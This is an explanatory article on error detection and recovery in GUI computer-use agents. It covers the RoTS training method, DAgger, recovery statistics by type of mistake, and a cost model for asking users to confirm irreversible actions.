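An agent can take unnecessary steps when it mistakenly detects an error. In an OSWorld task, an agent trained by Bu and colleagues was looking for discounted shirts when a page failed to load completely. It concluded that it was on the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

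Bu and colleagues mention two earlier attempts to build such corrections into agents. BacktrackAgent adds separate components that detect errors and go back, while GUI-Reflection trains the model on examples of correcting mistakes. They say that the errors in GUI-Reflection are artificial, and that training data in general consists mostly of errors that are recognisable at once. Their annotators found that some of 300 real failures became recognisable only several steps later.

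By then, going back is harder. A browser's Back button restores the previous page, but it may not restore the contents of a form, and it does not undo a setting that the agent changed along the way. The agent has to detect that something went wrong and identify which step caused it.

### When the same misreading hides the mistake

Checking the result works only if the agent can recognise its own mistake. If it chose the right button but clicked in the wrong place, the next screenshot will usually differ from what it expected. If it misread the screen, it may misread the next screenshot in the same way and not notice the error.

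Bu and colleagues describe an agent that had to save a report on processor use to the Desktop. It typed a correct command in the terminal but assumed that the terminal was already in the Desktop folder, so the file went to the home folder. The terminal would show much the same text either way, so the agent would have to look at the Desktop or check the terminal's current folder to find the mistake.

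Recovery rates by type of mistake fit this explanation. The table gives the average for five agents. A run can have more than one label.

| Mistake | Labelled runs | Completed afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4 |
| Wrong button or menu item | 64 | 43.1 |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6 |
| Click or drag in the wrong place | 105 | 35.2 |
| Necessary step left out | 67 | 28.6 |
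| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8 |
| Misunderstood goal | 23 | 16.7 |
| Wrong file, cell or slide | 40 | 12.7 |
| Failure to stop when finished | 13 | 11.1 |

Agents recovered most often from mistakes that tend to leave visible traces, such as misspelled text. They recovered least often when they misunderstood the task or what they were working on. These misunderstandings may be harder to repair once noticed, or may occur in harder tasks, so the table doesn't prove that agents overlooked them.

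GUI-Owl-7B noticed only 5.9% of the mistakes but still completed 15.6% of the tasks when it took over one step later. Bu and colleagues' measure of awareness therefore does not quite support their claim that an agent must be aware of an error to recover from it. An agent may notice a mistake after its first thought, or do the right thing next without commenting on it.

The figures may also overstate how well agents recognise their own mistakes. The wrong actions come from 12 agents, so the agent under test usually sees another model's mistake. Qwen3-VL-Plus, which had the highest score, was not among the 12, while OpenCUA-32B, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl-7B were. GPT-5.1 was also not among them but scored low, so this pattern is only suggestive. Comparing each agent's score on its own mistakes with its score on other agents' mistakes would settle the question.

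In another experiment on the same benchmark, the agent alone detected 60.4% of the mistakes, and a separate reviewing model detected 62.6%. When the reviewer also received accounts of other attempts at the same task, it detected 67.1%. Adding these accounts helped more than switching to a separate reviewer, perhaps because both models came from the Qwen family and tended to miss the same mistakes.

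Suppose half of an agent's mistakes are slips, of which it repairs 90%, and half are misreadings, of which it repairs 10%. With 95% accuracy per step and 50% of mistakes repaired overall, it would complete about 28% of 50-step tasks, compared with 78% if it repaired 90% of both kinds. Repairing every slip would raise the completion rate only to about 32%. To do better, the agent would need another source of information, such as a list of files or the page's element tree, or would have to misread fewer screens.

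### Training on agents' own mistakes

If demonstrations lack the screens that follow a mistake, developers can add them. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, the model performs the task and an expert gives the right action for every screen the model reaches. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, so it no longer grows with the square of the task's length unless u grows with T.

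They tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For office software, people would have to correct an agent on thousands of screens. Bu and colleagues replaced them with other models in a method called RoTS, which uses 20,000 tasks on virtual computers:

1. An agent attempts each task four times from the same starting state, and a judge model marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
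2. In a successful attempt, the software looks for a screen where the agent could easily go wrong. It returns to that screen by replaying the earlier actions and lets the agent continue, which exposes new mistakes.
3. In a failed attempt, a reviewing model finds the mistake, compares it with other attempts and writes advice. Another agent then tries to finish the task from that point with the advice.
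4. After 32 rounds of steps 2 and 3, other models remove the actions they consider wrong.

In step 2, the software chooses the screen with the highest value of

(1 − r) + 0.25 √(ln(V_previous + 1) / (V + 1)).

Here r is the share of the agent's proposed next actions that a judge model rates as correct. V is the number of times the search has continued from this screen, and V_previous is the same count for the screen before it. The first part favours screens where the agent often errs, and the second favours screens that the search has rarely continued from.

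The final training examples still contain the mistakes in their history, but the model learns to reproduce only the corrective action that follows.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-VL models on 800,000 examples, a tenth of them corrections. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.4% on OSWorld, up from 3.9% before training, but most of that gain could have come from the ordinary examples of computer use. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the corrections. The researchers compared RoTS with AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations, by training the 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each.

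| Ordinary examples | Corrections (10% of the data) | Mistakes noticed (%) | Completed after a mistake (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| Human | Of human mistakes | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Human | Of agents' mistakes | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| From RoTS | Of agents' mistakes | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 |

Replacing corrections of human mistakes with corrections of agents' mistakes raised recovery by 8 points and OSWorld success by 2.7, or about ten tasks. Bu and colleagues conclude that the new RoTS examples better match the mistakes agents make. But a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, carried out the recoveries and rewrote the reasoning in those examples, so some of the gain may come from imitating that model rather than from the change in mistakes. Having the same model correct the human mistakes would test this.

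The mistakes also came from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OpenCUA-7B and Qwen3-VL-Plus, not from the model being trained. DAgger uses the trained model's own mistakes and collects new ones as it improves. Bu and colleagues leave repeated rounds of collection for future work.

Too many corrections can make the model worse. When they made up 30% of the examples, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no corrections. The model may have learned to look for mistakes where there were none, as in the search for discounted shirts. Corrections of up to five steps raised success after a mistake from 12.1% to 20.7%, and removing the limit raised it only slightly more, to 22.1%.

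Generating the data took 16 days and cost about $48,100, or roughly $2.40 per task. These figures don't include training the two models on 64 and 128 graphics processors, or the work of the annotators who prepared the tasks.

The virtual computers also had to behave the same way each time, so the researchers closed browser pop-ups and turned off notifications and automatic updates, which are common causes of trouble in everyday use. The agent therefore learned to recover from its predecessors' mistakes on screens with unusually few interruptions, and the experiments don't show whether it recovers better when a cookie notice or a redesign caused the mistake.

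### Practising in unfamiliar software

In earlier examples, agents failed because they didn't know that the View menu opens the notes pane, or that a program needs the comma as a separator. An agent could discover such things by trying different actions in the program before the task begins. The RoTS data gives some idea of how much this could help. UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded in 20.5% of its attempts on average, but in 48.2% of the tasks at least one of its 68 attempts succeeded. Across the three agents, at least one attempt succeeded in 61.2% of the tasks.

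These attempts included restarts from promising screens and advice from a reviewing model, so they were more than simple repetition. They also required resetting the computer. A user's own account usually can't be reset, so the agent would need a copy of the program with invented data.

The agent also has to identify which attempt succeeded. The judge model's verdicts matched those of human experts on 90% of 500 attempts. If it wrongly accepted 5% of failed attempts at random, an impossible task would have a 97% chance of at least one false success in 68 attempts. Its real errors must cluster in certain tasks, since nearly 39% of the tasks had no recorded success. Even so, the 61.2% of tasks with a recorded success probably include some that no agent solved, and an agent that practised on those would learn the wrong procedure.

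Test-time training updates a model's weights after release, using the screens it is given. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* does this without labelled answers. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards clicks in the region where its answers agree. The method doesn't need a person or a judge model to score the answers, but it requires access to the model's weights and extra computation for every new program.

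Training a model on the position where most of its sampled clicks agree works when correct clicks cluster and the wrong ones are spread across the screen. If seven of ten clicks land on a button's old position and three on the new one, training makes the model more likely to click the old position. A model that has memorised positions could therefore become more confident and less accurate after a redesign, when adaptation matters most.

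Practice lets the agent see what a control does, which avoids one weakness of checking a single screenshot. If an update swapped the functions of the star and flag buttons in a mail program, pressing both in a test mailbox would reveal the change.

### Actions that the agent cannot undo

All the methods that work after a mistake assume that someone can still repair it. An agent can close the wrong menu with one click, but it may be unable to reverse a purchase, a permanent deletion or a message to a customer, even if it recognises the mistake immediately. In Ross and colleagues' second bound, u is large for irreversible actions, so even a low error rate can cause serious harm.

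Asking the user first is worthwhile when the expected harm exceeds the cost of the interruption. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, r the probability that the agent repairs it afterwards, k the cost of the repair, L the loss without one and c the cost of asking. If the user would always spot the mistake, the agent should ask when

p × [r × k + (1 − r) × L] > c.

Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are wrong and a question takes up half a minute of the user's time. A wrong purchase that the agent cannot cancel takes the user an hour to sort out, so the expected loss is 1.2 minutes and the question is worth asking. A wrong filter in a shop's search results might waste five minutes if it goes unnoticed, but the agent corrects it within a few seconds 60% of the time. The expected loss is then under three seconds, so the question is not worth the user's time.

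tianpan.co makes a similar recommendation, with stricter checks before payments, deletions and messages than before scrolling. None of the experiments above measured how many harmful actions such a rule would prevent, or how many questions users would tolerate.

The question also has to give the user enough information to catch a mistake. If the agent has misread the screen and asks "Shall I order the blue jacket?", the user may agree while the basket contains a black one. Showing the basket, with its current contents and total, lets the user notice what the agent missed. The software should check the page again after the user agrees, because a person may take minutes to reply, and a ticket that cost $500 when the agent asked may cost $700 by then.

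An agent that decides when to ask the user for confirmation needs to recognize which actions cannot be undone. If an update changes the Done button from saving a draft to publishing it, an agent that still treats Done as saving a draft will click it without asking. A program that intercepts the request to publish can require confirmation whatever the button is called, but only if the application gives it access to that request.
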